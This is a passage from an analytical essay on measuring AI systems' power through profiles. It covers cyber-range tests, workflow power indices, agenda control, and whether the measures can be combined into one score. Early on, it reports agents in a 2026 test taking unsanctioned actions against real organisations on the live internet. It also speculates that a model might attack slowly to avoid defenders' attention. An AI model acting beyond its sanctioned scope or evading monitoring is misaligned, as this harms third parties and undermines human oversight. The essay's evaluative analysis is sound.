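Two models that succeeded in every completed run would then have very different power over a defended company, with an M of about 0.20 for the faster model and 0.01 for the slower. The security team's hours also matter, because a team that works from nine to five leaves the company unwatched for 16 hours each night, slightly longer than GPT-6.2 Astra's median run. A model that knew about the defenders might also work differently, perhaps more slowly to avoid attention, so only a test with real defenders can determine M.

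Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. But he also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. An evaluator therefore can't adjust the figure downwards for every company. The figure may already be about right for a firm with old software and no security staff.

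### What models do without permission

AISI told the models to attack in all these tests, so the success rates measure their ability to attack. Measuring their propensity to attack requires separate evidence, such as AISI's September 2026 report that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attack activity in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

An accident during testing also provided some evidence. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* reports that in 10 of 122 runs in July 2026, AI agents that were supposed to attack a simulated network took action against real people and organisations on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of the unsanctioned actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the rest.

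The overall rate of 10 in 122, or about 8 per cent, is an average over the seven models AISI was testing, not the propensity of any one of them. It understates the rate for the model that misbehaved most. The conditions were also unusual in that, according to OpenAI, the agents had internet access to download tools, but nobody had told them explicitly how they could and could not use it. A profile should record that ambiguity beside the rate, because clearer instructions might lower the rate. It should still include the result, since people who deploy agents also give them unclear instructions.

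### Position inside a workflow

A cyber range measures what an outsider could do to an organisation, but the manufacturing company's accounts agent is already inside, and its power comes from its place in the payment process. In *Exploring Measures of Agentic Power for Organisational Workflow Structures*, Marino, van Binsbergen and colleagues propose several ways to score such a position.

Marino and colleagues describe a process as a Petri net, a diagram made of places and tasks. A place can hold tokens, which stand for things such as an invoice waiting for a check. A task can go ahead when every place leading into it holds enough tokens. It uses up those tokens and puts new ones in the places that follow. They then list which agents, human or artificial, can perform each task.

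In one example, the process splits into two branches, and both must finish before the last task can begin. The process could be the payment of an invoice. Any of three agents can open the invoice, and any of them can release the money at the end. In between, either of two clerks can match the invoice to the delivery, but only the AI agent can run the fraud check. The company therefore needs the AI agent and at least one clerk.

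The Shapley–Shubik index, which Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik devised in 1954 for voting in committees, turns this into a score. If the three agents arrive at work in a random order, the pivotal agent is the one whose arrival first makes it possible to finish the process.

| Order of arrival | Pivotal agent |
|---|---|
| Clerk 1, clerk 2, AI agent | AI agent |
| Clerk 2, clerk 1, AI agent | AI agent |
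| Clerk 1, AI agent, clerk 2 | AI agent |
| Clerk 2, AI agent, clerk 1 | AI agent |
| AI agent, clerk 1, clerk 2 | Clerk 1 |
| AI agent, clerk 2, clerk 1 | Clerk 2 |

The AI agent is pivotal in four of the six orders and each clerk in one, so the agent's score is 4/6 = 0.667 and each clerk's is 1/6 = 0.167. The Banzhaf index, a related measure, counts the groups of colleagues that can finish the process only if a given agent joins them. There are three such groups for the AI agent and one for each clerk, which gives the AI agent a share of 0.6 and each clerk 0.2.

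These scores are closely related to M. When everyone is at work, the AI agent has an M of 1 over whether the payment goes out, and each clerk has an M of 0 because the other clerk can do the same job. If clerk 2 is on holiday, clerk 1's M rises to 1. The Shapley–Shubik index averages an agent's M over all the orders of arrival, counting only the colleagues who are already there when the agent arrives. It is useful for a company that does not know who will be absent, but the M for a normal Monday is more useful to a supplier waiting to be paid that day.

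The calculation can also show what a change in permissions would do. Suppose the finance director allows clerk 1 to run the fraud check. Clerk 1 can then complete the process alone, and clerk 2 and the AI agent can complete it together. Clerk 1 becomes pivotal in four orders, and the AI agent's score falls from 0.667 to 0.167. With everyone at work, the agent's M falls from 1 to 0.

### Why the scores disagree

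In another example, three tasks follow one another. All three agents can perform the first two, but only one can perform the last. Marino and colleagues calculated four scores for this bottleneck.

| Score | Agent that can perform the last task | Each of the other two |
|---|---|---|
| Gatekeeper | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Usability | 0.407 | 0.296 |
| Shapley–Shubik | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Banzhaf | 1.000 | 0.000 |

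The gatekeeper index misses the bottleneck. It credits an agent for performing a task that others must wait for, and divides the credit among all the agents who could have performed it. Nothing comes after the last task, so being the only agent who can perform it earns no credit. A company that used this index to check its accounts agent could conclude that the agent had no special power, even though no payment could leave the company without it.

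The same problem appears in a more elaborate table football example. Only the attackers can score, yet the gatekeeper index gives them zero because no one plays after them. The attackers do count as important under the two voting indices. After Marino and colleagues added an opposing team, some power also shifted from the attackers to the midfield on these indices when the opponents played a more defensive formation. This suggests that the indices could account for an adversary, provided that someone has included it in the diagram.

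The usability index gives an agent credit for each task it can perform, again shared with the other agents that can perform it. It detects the bottleneck but makes it look minor. But it distinguishes a sudden bottleneck from a step-by-step decline in the number of qualified agents, while the voting indices are 1, 0 and 0 in both cases.

The Shapley–Shubik score is 1 because the agent at the end can perform all three tasks and needs nobody else. If it could perform only the last task, and either of the others could perform the first two, it would score 0.667, as in the invoice example. Its M over completion would be 1 in both cases when everyone is present. An evaluator who wants to know whether an agent can block a process should therefore report M directly and use the index to show how much the agent depends on others.

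Nobody has yet shown that these scores predict what happens in a real organisation. Marino and colleagues tested them on small abstract processes and on table football. Their model assumes that agents do their assigned work whenever they can, so it cannot represent an agent that stalls or pursues another aim. It also includes only the routes drawn in the diagram. If the finance director can order a payment by telephoning the bank, a diagram that omits this overstates the AI agent's power.

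The voting indices are also hard to calculate for large organisations, because they consider every possible group of agents and the number of groups doubles with each agent added. Twenty agents form about a million groups, and a hundred form more than 10^30. An evaluator could probably estimate the indices by sampling random orders of arrival. Building an accurate diagram of a large company would take more work, since staff often get things done in ways that no manual describes.

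### Control over what reaches a decision

An agent can have power over a process by stopping it at the end or by choosing what goes into it at the start. Choosing what goes in is a form of agenda control, the second face of power. The political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued in 1962 that anyone who studies only open decisions will miss this kind of power.

Suppose a city committee receives 200 grant applications. An AI system picks 20 for the committee to read, and the committee funds half of those. The system has no vote, and elected members approve every grant. But being shortlisted raises an application's probability of success from 0 to 0.5, so the system's M over whether it is funded is 0.5.

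None of Marino and colleagues' scores would capture this effect. The gatekeeper index would at least reflect the system's early position. If shortlisting and voting are both indispensable, the system and the committee would each score 0.5 on the Shapley–Shubik index. But the process ends properly with ten grants whichever applications the system leaves out, so every score would stay the same even if the system left out all the applications from one neighbourhood. A profile can show the difference by listing the applicants as targets.

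The city could measure this power by taking 20 of the 180 rejected applications at random and mixing them in with the shortlisted ones, without telling the committee which are which. If the committee judged each application on its merits and approved 6 of these 20, the estimated approval rate for rejected applications would be 30 per cent. Across all 180, the system would have kept the committee from seeing about 54 applications it would have liked to fund. Because the sample is small, the 95 per cent interval for that number is wide, from about 21 to 98, but even 21 would be more than the number of grants.

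Tumin and Edelmann argue in *AI Power at Tempo* that AI has created a fourth face of power, "pre-emptive power", which determines what people see, what gets priority and what happens by default before anyone formally decides. Much of this seems to fit Bachrach and Baratz's second face already. Tumin and Edelmann's emphasis on defaults is still useful, because a default can settle thousands of cases without a meeting. For example, if an AI system closes every complaint that nobody reviews within ten days, its power grows when staff are too busy to review complaints.

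A system can also influence a decision by summarising the evidence. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, point out that an agent compiling evidence for a policy document makes many small choices about what to include and how to present it. An evaluator could test the effect of these choices by giving some officials the AI system's summary of a file and others a colleague's summary of the same file, then comparing what they recommend.

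### What an incident can show

Accounts of an incident can give a lot of detail but little about policy. One example is an attack in late November 2026 on the UK's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays pensions and benefits. The table combines accounts from IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* and LBC's *Cyber attack on DWP was 'AI-enabled', says Burnham*.

| Issue | Reported effect |
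|---|---|
| Whether people could use online pension and benefit services | Some services stayed offline for more than 48 hours |
| Whether people received their regular payments | None; payments continued as normal |
| Whether personal data stayed private | No evidence of loss at the time, but the investigation continued |
| Whether people lost benefits because they missed an appointment | The department said it would not penalise anyone the attack had prevented from attending |
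| How the department used its staff | It assigned 600 extra people to its telephone lines |

The attack substantially affected access to services but had no reported effect on regular payments, so a pensioner who relied on those payments might not have noticed the attack. Saying only that AI had attacked the British government would leave out most of this detail.

The department took the services offline itself as a precaution. The shutdown still counts as an effect of the attack, but who caused it matters for the "refusal and reversal" field. An organisation that shuts down its own website can choose, within limits, when to restore it. If an attacker has destroyed its records, it may have nothing to restore.

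The AI system's role in the attack is much less certain. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that the speed and nature of the activity indicated the use of AI tools. The government had not publicly identified the tools, and its assessment was not a completed forensic finding. No one said publicly who was behind the attack. The holder field would therefore have to read "unknown attackers, probably with AI tools".

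Even a complete account of the attack would not be enough to calculate M, which depends on two probabilities that can't be estimated from one incident. For example, p1 is 0.005 if five attacks in a thousand take a service offline, and 0.5 if five in ten do. The news could look the same in both cases, since reporters mostly hear about the attacks that succeed. An evaluator would also need to know how many attempts failed, and the target might not have noticed those.

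The baseline is just as important, because an attacker without AI might have done the same thing. IBTimes UK reports that the NCSC saw a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks from September 2026, but that they used known weaknesses and gave the attackers no capabilities that ordinary attackers lacked. The tools made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. So the M of the AI tools over one determined attack might be small, but their M over whether a department suffers any successful attack in a year could be large, because there would be more attempts.

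Canada's government and the European Commission were also recent targets of AI-assisted attacks, according to The Jakarta Post. A row describing such an attack needs the issue it affected as well as the target's name. Reading a ministry's files, blocking its website and altering its payments affect different issues, so grouping them as "attacks on governments" would be almost as uninformative as giving a single number for the system's power.

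Reading a government's files is also different from changing its policy. A thief could copy every document about a planned tax without changing the tax rate. He might then use the documents to threaten the government, which would make them part of the base of his power, but an evaluator would still have to show that the threat changed the government's decision.

The attack on the pensions department had some political consequences. Burnham ordered an expert-led review of the incident and a rapid assessment of cyber defences across government, which presumably would not have happened that week without the attack. He also announced a new cabinet committee on AI. It is harder to tell whether he would have done that anyway, because AISI had written to him over the same weekend about how rapidly AI was advancing. The attackers probably did not want better government security, so this may be a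 case of negative power in Dahl's sense.

### Changing a government's decision

To show that an AI system has power over a government's decisions, an evaluator has to estimate how often those decisions would have been different without the system. Cyber ranges, workflow scores and incident reports do not provide that estimate. Neither do the persuasion trials on members of the public, because officials have to answer to superiors, follow legal procedures and defend their decisions afterwards.

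The standard tests of AI agents are not much help. Rystrøm and colleagues examined 1,304 papers on such tests to see whether the tests suited public bodies. A suitable test needed realistic public-sector tasks that connect into a whole process, and it had to report cost and fairness as well as accuracy. No test met all the criteria, and the largest gaps were in relevance to the public sector and in the range of results reported.

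Testing the whole process matters because the decision itself may be only a small part of it. Rystrøm and colleagues note that reviewers of earlier failures, including the Dutch benefits scandal and Michigan's MIDAS system, often blame too much attention to the moment of decision and too little to the steps before and after it. But even a test that met all their criteria would mainly measure how well an agent does a government's work. It could leave the agent's influence unclear, since ministers might ignore excellent briefings or follow poor ones.

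Researchers could measure this more directly by giving civil servants the same case file and adding an AI-written briefing in favour of option A to a random half of the copies. The difference in how often the two groups recommend A would be the briefing's M over the officials. This alone would not show power over the government, because a minister may reject the recommendation.

In an invented example, the briefing raises the probability that an official recommends A from 0.40 to 0.60. The minister adopts A with probability 0.70 if the official recommends it and 0.30 if not. If the briefing reaches the minister only through the official, then

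p1 = 0.60 × 0.70 + 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.54

p2 = 0.40 × 0.70 + 0.60 × 0.30 = 0.46

M = 0.54 − 0.46 = 0.08

The briefing's M over the minister is 0.08, which is its M over the official (0.20) multiplied by the official's M over the minister (0.40). A briefing can therefore have a large effect on the official but a small one on the minister. The multiplication fails if the minister uses the same AI system, because the system can then also influence the minister directly and can seem to confirm the official's advice independently.

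Measuring the two links separately also makes the experiment more practical. At the usual 5 per cent significance level, the evaluator would need about 95 officials in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.20 between the groups. To have the same chance of detecting the final difference of 0.08 directly, she would need about 610 comparable ministerial decisions in each group, and few ministers make that many decisions of one kind.

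An AI system's power over legislators would be hard to measure. An evaluator could offer an AI research assistant to a random half of them and compare how the two halves vote. But party discipline settles many votes in advance, and members with the assistant will talk to those without it, so it could affect both groups' votes. Local planning decisions may be a better place to start. If a country introduced the same assistant in its councils in a random order, evaluators could compare decisions on thousands of similar applications between councils that had it and councils still waiting. The results would describe the assistant's power over planning committees, but its power over a national cabinet would have to be measured separately.

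## Can the entries be combined into one number?

An evaluator who gives an AI system's power as one number has to weigh effects on some people against effects on others, and one kind of effect against another. Dahl thought that no general rule could do this. He compared himself with the New Haven Police Department. He could almost always get each of ten students to come to class for an exam on a Friday afternoon, when they would rather have left town. The police could stop about half of the students who parked near his office from overstaying the legal limit. Dahl thought nobody could say who had more power without first deciding to treat the two cases as comparable, because no valid scale combines the issue, the number of targets and the change in probability.

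Counting changed responses instead would treat every response as equal. If 40 students would otherwise have overstayed, the police change 20 responses and Dahl changes 10. The count would then give the police twice as much power, because it treats moving a car as equal to giving up a Friday afternoon. It would also rank a chatbot that gets a thousand people to try a new toothpaste far above one that gets a hundred people to stop taking their medicine.

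### Comparing one thing at a time

Dahl's remedy was to hold two of the three quantities fixed and compare the third. This works best for the change in probability. In his example, there is a 0.6 probability that at least two-thirds of the Democratic senators will support federal aid to education. Nothing Dahl does changes that probability, but it might rise to 0.8 if Lyndon Johnson, the majority leader, works for the measure. The targets and the issue are the same, so Johnson clearly has more power than Dahl.

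The other two quantities, the people affected and the issues, are harder to compare even with the rest held fixed. A professor who can sway 49 undergraduates on federal aid has less power than one who can sway 49 senators, although the number of people is the same. Dahl also imagines that he can get his son to bathe and brush his teeth every evening, while a neighbour can get his own son to serve him breakfast in bed. Dahl gets two responses and the neighbour gets one, but few parents would compare their power by counting responses. The strictest rule is that one party's scope is greater only if it contains every response in the other's scope and at least one more. A looser rule treats a broad class of responses as equivalent and counts them. Dahl left the choice of rule to the researcher, who has to make it for a particular purpose.

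Dahl used a study of a large Southern city to show what can go wrong. The researcher had asked local leaders to pick, from a list of forty, the ten people they would want to decide on a project for the community. The answers suggested a pyramid, with a few top leaders making the key decisions. Dahl objected that the question did not distinguish between local taxes, schools and efforts to attract industry, so the answers could not show whether a small group ran everything or different people ran different things. A survey that asked experts to name the most powerful AI system would have the same defect.

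Dahl's ranking of 34 senators kept two issues apart. He and his colleagues compared the senators in pairs, using votes from 1946 to 1954. One senator ranked above another if the Senate was more likely to pass a bill that the first favoured and the second opposed than a bill on which they took the opposite sides. Sorting the senators into three groups on each issue gives these counts:

| | High on foreign policy | Medium on foreign policy | Low on foreign policy |
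|---|---|---|---|
| High on tax | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Medium on tax | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Low on tax | 4 | 5 | 2 |

Only Walter George, Clyde Hoey and Burnet Maybank were high on both. If standing on the two issues were unrelated, we would expect about 12 × 11/34 = 3.9 senators to be high on both, so there is no sign in these figures of a general power that carried over between issues. Pat McCarran came last on foreign policy and seventh on tax. Averaging the two ranks would put him somewhere in the middle, which would mislead a lobbyist on either issue.

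The ranking is weak evidence of real influence because of the chameleon problem. For example, Hoey would have ranked as high as George if he had followed George on every vote, although Dahl had no evidence that he did. An evaluator could likewise overrate a purchasing assistant that copies another assistant's recommendations.

### How the weights decide the order

The usual way to combine entries is to give each row a weight and take the average. Suppose two shopping assistants can affect whether a customer buys an extended warranty and whether the customer agrees to share medical records. System A has an M of 0.6 on the warranty and 0.1 on the records, and system B has 0.3 on both.

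| Way of combining the entries | A | B | More powerful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.35 | 0.30 | A |
| Weight of 0.3 on the warranty, 0.7 on the records | 0.25 | 0.30 | B |
| Highest entry only | 0.60 | 0.30 | A |
| Lowest entry only | 0.10 | 0.30 | B |
| Equal weights, with the records split into two rows | 0.27 | 0.30 | B |

The first and second rows use the same measurements. The two systems tie when the warranty has a weight of 0.4, so anyone who gives it more weight will rank A as more powerful, and anyone who gives it less will rank B higher. Better experiments would estimate the four entries more precisely, but they could not show how much a medical record matters compared with a warranty.

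Splitting an issue in two also changes the weights, though this is easier to overlook. In the last row of the table, the evaluator lists sharing medical records with an insurer and sharing them with a researcher as separate issues, and each system's M is the same for both. With equal weights, medical records now count twice, and B takes the lead. An evaluator who says she used no weights has therefore still chosen them by deciding how to divide the issues. A developer that helped draw up the list could improve its system's score by splitting the issues on which the system has little power.

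### Comparisons that need no weights

Some comparisons don't depend on the weights. A third assistant, C, with an M of 0.6 on the warranty and 0.3 on the records, is at least as powerful as A and B on both issues and more powerful than each on one. C therefore *dominates* A and B, and its average is higher than theirs for any positive weights. The evaluator only has to decide how to treat negative entries, since an assistant that drives customers away from warranties also has power over them.

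Dominance becomes rare as a profile grows. If two systems' entries were unrelated, one system would lead on every row of a two-row profile half the time, but on every row of a ten-row profile only about once in 500 comparisons. Measurement error makes dominance even harder to establish, because one uncertain row can leave it in doubt. Without dominance, an evaluator can still report the weight at which the systems' order changes. Readers who would all put more than 0.4 on the warranty can agree that A is more powerful than B without agreeing on an exact weight.

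A related ordering compares everything that two agents could do, instead of their entries in a table. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) describes an agent's position by the set of *lotteries* available to it. A lottery is a list of possible final outcomes with their probabilities, and each strategy open to the agent produces a lottery. A position gives more power than another if it offers every lottery that the other offers and at least one more. For example, an accounts agent that can hold or release payments becomes more powerful if it can also change their amounts and keeps all its old options.

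This ordering covers some important cases. Tarsney argues that, with a little idealization, doing nothing gives an agent that survives the same lottery as one that has been destroyed, and the surviving agent usually has other lotteries available too. Free information also never removes an option, because the agent can ignore what it learns. But he concedes that real choices rarely fit this pattern, since most actions close off some possibilities while opening others.

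He therefore tries a looser ordering, in which an evaluator may relabel the outcomes before comparing the sets. This ordering can rank many more positions, but it ignores what the outcomes are. An agent choosing between two lamp colours would count as having the same power as one choosing whether to approve a loan. Empowerment has the same defect as a measure of power over people.

Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of this kind can reliably predict what an agent with unknown goals will choose. He compares two positions the agent could be in, using four possible outcomes. In the first, the agent can rule out one outcome, and each of the other three then has probability 1/3. In the second, it can raise one outcome's probability to 1/2, which leaves 1/6 for each of the others.

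An agent that likes every outcome except one prefers the first position, where it can avoid the bad outcome for certain instead of with probability 5/6. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers the second position, where it gets that outcome with probability 1/2 instead of 1/3. The position an unknown agent is more likely to prefer therefore depends on which kind of agent is more common.

One candidate is the highest probability with which the agent can make the outcome fall in a given set, averaged over every possible set. The two positions tie at 0.646 on this measure, although hardly any agent of either sort would be indifferent between them. The proof does not rule out numbers made for other purposes, and POWER avoids the difficulty by fixing a distribution of goals at the start. Combining a profile's entries raises a similar problem, except that the ranking depends on the weights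 given to the issues rather than on the agent's goals. Someone who mainly fears one disaster and someone who mainly hopes for one benefit can rank two systems differently from the same entries.

An extra permission doesn't always raise the entries in a profile, because people may react to it. Suppose the assistant that recommends hospital suppliers also gains the ability to place orders. It can still write the same recommendations, but managers who know about the new permission might check them more carefully, which could lower its M through recommendations from 0.45 to 0.30. Baldwin made the same point about states, arguing that more power in one setting may mean less in another. Given the managers' reaction, the new position no longer includes everything the old one offered, so the set ordering cannot rank the two.

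### The case for one number

People who make decisions often have no time for a long table. A minister given four hundred rows will probably read only the first page, and a journalist will pick whichever row makes the best headline. A decision such as whether to buy a system is also yes or no, so somebody will have to weigh the rows against one another anyway. If the weights are published in an index, others can see them and object, which they can't do when an official reads the whole table and weighs the rows by impression.

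Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2025) make a fuller argument for summary measures in *The AI Power Disparity Index*, which proposes an index to track how AI changes the distribution of power in society. Part of their argument is that institutions that spread and check power help make a democracy legitimate, and that citizens cannot hold anyone to account for a shift in power that nobody has documented. The V-Dem project already tracks how democratic each country is from year to year, and they want something comparable for power over AI.

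The other part is practical. An index can change what powerful organisations do, even if experts could find flaws in it. The Human Development Index helped policymakers look beyond income. The Herfindahl–Hirschman Index, which measures how far a few firms dominate a market, helps American regulators judge the risk of monopoly. Kim and colleagues also report that AI developers became more transparent, on average, after researchers began to score them on it.

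The monopoly index, however, adds up the squares of firms' market shares, which are all fractions of the same total. A firm with 40 per cent of sales has twice the share of a firm with 20 per cent, whichever customers it serves. An index of AI power would lack this advantage, because power over warranties and power over medical records are not shares of any total.

The proposal is closer to a profile than its name suggests. Kim and colleagues, including Lazar, call it "futile" to look for a single absolute measure of one party's power over many others. For each pair of parties, they would record the bases, means, scope and degree (Dahl's "amount") of power, and the costs to both sides. They would publish a power profile for each party, a set of figures for each pair and a written report on the details. They leave open whether to aggregate further.

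The index would also measure the power of universities, civil society, technology companies and governments, whereas this kind of profile describes the power of AI systems. It would count a company's power over a university through research grants, but not an accounts agent's power over one supplier. It could show that power was moving towards technology companies, but it would do little to help a hospital choose which assistant to buy.

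Kim and colleagues would leave the design to a varied group of experts, who answer questions in several rounds, revising after each summary of the group's views until the answers settle. The experts stay anonymous so that people from large companies do not dominate the discussion. This is a sensible way to choose indicators and could produce weights that many people accept, but the weights would still reflect what that group valued. The proposal follows the official handbook on composite indices, which includes a step for testing how sensitive the results are to choices like these. Such a test would reveal a reversal like the one between systems A and B, and anyone who publishes a single score should also publish the test's result.

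### Adding up across people

Even on a single issue, an evaluator who wants one number has to combine effects on different people. A plain sum lets a large gain for one person cancel out a loss for another. Heitzig and Potham wanted an AI system to protect people with little power, so they derived a different rule from a list of axioms. It applies to individual power, the human's ability to attain a range of goals:

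P = −log2 of the sum over people of 2^(−ξ × I)

Here I is each person's individual power in bits, and ξ (xi) is a positive number that sets how much inequality counts against the total. Two of the axioms matter most. The first is that moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one, without reversing their order, must raise P. The second is that adding a person with unlimited power must leave P unchanged, so nobody can improve the score by making the strongest stronger without limit.

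| Individual power of two people (bits) | Sum | P with ξ = 0.5 | P with ξ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 6 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 6 and 2 | 8 | 0.68 | 1.91 |
| 6 and 0 | 6 | −0.17 | −0.02 |

Suppose an AI system takes one person from 3 bits to 6 and another from 3 bits to 0. The sum stays at 6, but P with ξ = 1 falls from 2 to −0.02. P is therefore a better measure than the sum for an evaluator worried about people losing control of their lives.

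But the axioms do not determine the value of ξ. With ξ = 1, two people at 3 bits each score higher than two people at 6 and 2. With ξ = 0.5, they score lower. ξ also determines which losses can't be offset by gains to others. At ξ = 1, if one person falls from 1 bit to 0, no gain to a single other person who starts at 1 bit can make up for it. At ξ = 2, even gains to three such people can't, however large. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that this is a strong aversion to inequality and defend it with the idea that individuals have some minimal rights. Someone who would accept a small loss for one person in return for large gains for many others could reasonably reject it.

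The rule is also unsuitable for comparing groups of different sizes. With ξ = 1, one person with 3 bits scores 3, two such people together score 2, and eight score 0, the same as one person with no choice. Each extra person lowers the total unless their power is unlimited. This doesn't matter if an evaluator compares the same eight people before and after a system arrives, but a comparison between an assistant with a thousand users and one with a million would be meaningless.

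P measures how much power people have, so an evaluator has to calculate it with and without an AI system to find the system's effect. The comparison would still not show who lost power or over what. One of the axioms requires P to stay the same if two people swap places. That is a fair principle for distributing power, but a regulator who saw P fall from 2 to −0.02 would have to go back to the individual figures to find the person who needed help.

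### Does general ability drive every entry?

These difficulties would matter much less if the entries rose and fell together. If a more capable model were better at everything, including persuading customers, breaking into networks and influencing officials, one score for general ability would predict the whole profile, and the choice of weights would hardly affect how systems ranked. Whether the entries do rise and fall together is an empirical question, and the answer could be yes even if Dahl was right that no scale is valid in principle.

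Combining the entries makes some sense because AI systems' abilities seem to improve together. A later release of GPT-4o was more persuasive than an earlier one, and newer OpenAI models took over AISI's hardest simulated network where an older one had failed. A language model also uses much of the same knowledge and reasoning to write a sales pitch as to write a computer program, so we should expect improvements in one ability to improve others.

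Even strongly correlated entries can rank two systems differently. If two entries follow a bell-shaped distribution across systems and have a correlation of 0.9, the system that scores higher on one also scores higher on the other about 86 per cent of the time. At a correlation of 0.7, which most social scientists would call strong, the figure is 75 per cent. A buyer who compared two systems on the wrong entry would then pick the one with less power on the relevant entry a quarter of the time.

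The best evidence on two such entries comes from the first British petition experiment, where the correlation between changing opinions and getting signatures was 0.05. On the same assumption, the version that changed more opinions would get more signatures only about 52 per cent of the time. With 15 versions to compare, the true correlation could be anywhere from roughly −0.5 to 0.55. Even at 0.55, the version that changed more opinions would get fewer signatures in nearly a third of comparisons. These were also two effects of the same conversations on the same kind of people, so they have much more in common than persuading a voter and taking over a network do.

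Special training can also change one entry without changing the others. Such training made a small model that runs on a laptop about as persuasive as an early GPT-4o, but did not obviously help it with computer networks. A general ability score would probably have placed the small model well below GPT-4o and so understated its power over opinions.

A bigger problem for the argument is that M depends on access as well as ability. The accounts agent's power over payments comes from its permissions, so its M for simply withholding approval would stay at 0.97 even if the company replaced its model with a much more capable one. Permissions are likely to differ greatly between a chatbot, a coding agent and a payments system, and a test of the model alone cannot detect those differences.

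General ability should therefore be most informative when everything else is fixed. If a hospital is choosing among five models for the same job, with the same tools and the same staff to check their work, a general score may well predict which will influence its managers most. The hospital could test that by measuring a few rows for all five. The score is much less informative for comparisons across different jobs.

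This fits Baldwin's view that no political resource is nearly as fungible as money. A state cannot easily exchange its ability to deter a nuclear attack for leadership of the developing countries.

Baldwin's example of the opposite view was a formula by Ray Cline, a former senior CIA official. Cline added scores for a country's population and territory, its economic capability, and its military capability, then multiplied the total by a score for strategy and will. The United States scored 35 and the Soviet Union 67.5. Baldwin objected that the formula mostly ignored whom each country might be trying to influence and what it wanted them to do.

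Cline also gave higher marks for strategy to countries with clear plans to expand. The Soviet Union got 0.8 and the United States 0.3. Because strategy is part of the multiplier, that gap alone changes a country's total by half of its combined score for size, economy and armed forces. Only near the end of the book did Cline set out the strategy he preferred for the United States, and he admitted that the earlier analysis had assumed it. A reader who saw only the final scores of 35 and 67.5 could not tell how much they depended on his judgment of strategy.

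An evaluator could test how fungible an AI model's ability is by replacing the model with a stronger one, keeping the permissions the same, and measuring every row again. Suppose the average M over ten rows rises by 0.10. The ability carries over well across rows if each one rose by about 0.10, but not if two rose by 0.50 and the other eight did not change. At present, it seems reasonable to treat a language model's ability as more fungible than a tank and much less fungible than money.

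### When one number is enough

A single number is enough when the question is about one target and one issue. A supplier that wants to know whether the accounts agent can delay its payment needs only the M for that row, perhaps with its uncertainty. A single number also does little harm when one system dominates another, because any reasonable weights would rank the two systems in the same order.

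A single number can also be enough when the decision-maker measures every effect in the same unit. Suppose an insurer covers a company against mistakes by its accounts agent. It estimates a 0.05 chance that the agent will wrongly withhold payments in a given year, an M of 0.97 if it does, and a loss of $200,000 if the suppliers go unpaid. The expected loss is 0.05 × 0.97 × $200,000 = $9,700. If the expected loss from leaked bank details, calculated the same way, is $8,000, the insurer can add the two and use the total of $17,700 to set a premium. The sum is meaningful to the insurer because it pays for both kinds of loss in dollars, but a supplier that might go bankrupt over a late payment would not accept the same weights.

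For other purposes, the spread of the entries shows how much the choice of weights could matter. A weighted average always lies between the lowest and highest entries. If every entry is between 0.95 and 1, changing the weights can change the average by at most 0.05. The same is true if every entry is below 0.05. System A has entries of 0.1 and 0.6, so its average could be almost anything between them, and a reader needs to see both. An evaluator who publishes an average can easily print the lowest and highest entries beside it, along with the number of untested rows.

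Entries close to 1 on every issue would describe something like what Tarsney calls absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. He thinks the gaps in his orderings matter less in this case, because a position with absolute power offers every possible lottery and so ranks above nearly all others. The combined number would still not show whether anyone else had the same power. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that whoever suggests a topping will get it, so each of them has absolute power over the pizza. Similarly, an AI system with a perfect score over a company's decisions might share that power with managers who could overrule it whenever they liked, or it might be the only party whose suggestions anyone follows.

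## How could profiles be used in evaluation and regulation?

Testing an AI system to produce a profile is worthwhile only if the profile helps someone make a decision, such as whether to release a model or let an agent pay bills. Developers and regulators already make such decisions using simpler descriptions of AI systems.

### Agentic profiles

The nearest existing practice is the "agentic profile", which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) proposed in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* for comparing AI agents. It scores an agent from 0 to 5 on four dimensions: *autonomy* (how far it can act without outside direction), *efficacy* (how much it can affect its environment), *goal complexity* (how well it can pursue goals with many parts) and *generality* (how wide a range of tasks it can do).

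| Agent | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The efficacy score combines the agent's degree of control with the kind of environment it acts in. An environment can be simulated, physical, or "mediated", meaning the agent affects the world only through people. An agent with limited control over a physical environment scores 3, the same as one with intermediate control over a mediated environment. AlphaGo scores 1 because it can affect only a game.

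These scores can help an owner decide how closely to supervise an agent. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest that periodic review may be enough for an agent with an autonomy score of 1, while an agent with a score of 4 may need continuous monitoring and a way to override it. They also point out that the same model can have very different profiles depending on its tools and surroundings.

The four scores in a profile describe the agent, not its relation to a target. The Waymo's efficacy score is 4 whether the person affected is its passenger, a cyclist at the next junction or a taxi driver who loses a fare, although the car has a different power over each of them. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel mention empowerment as a possible measure of control, but that measure would not distinguish between these people either.

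The accounts agent is hard to place on the efficacy scale because it moves money without a person in between but handles no physical objects. It would probably score 3, like Claude 3.5, which could also act through other software, but an agent that could only order stationery might score the same. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call efficacy a loose proxy for causal power and want more specific analysis for each sector.

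### Rules based on computing, field and user

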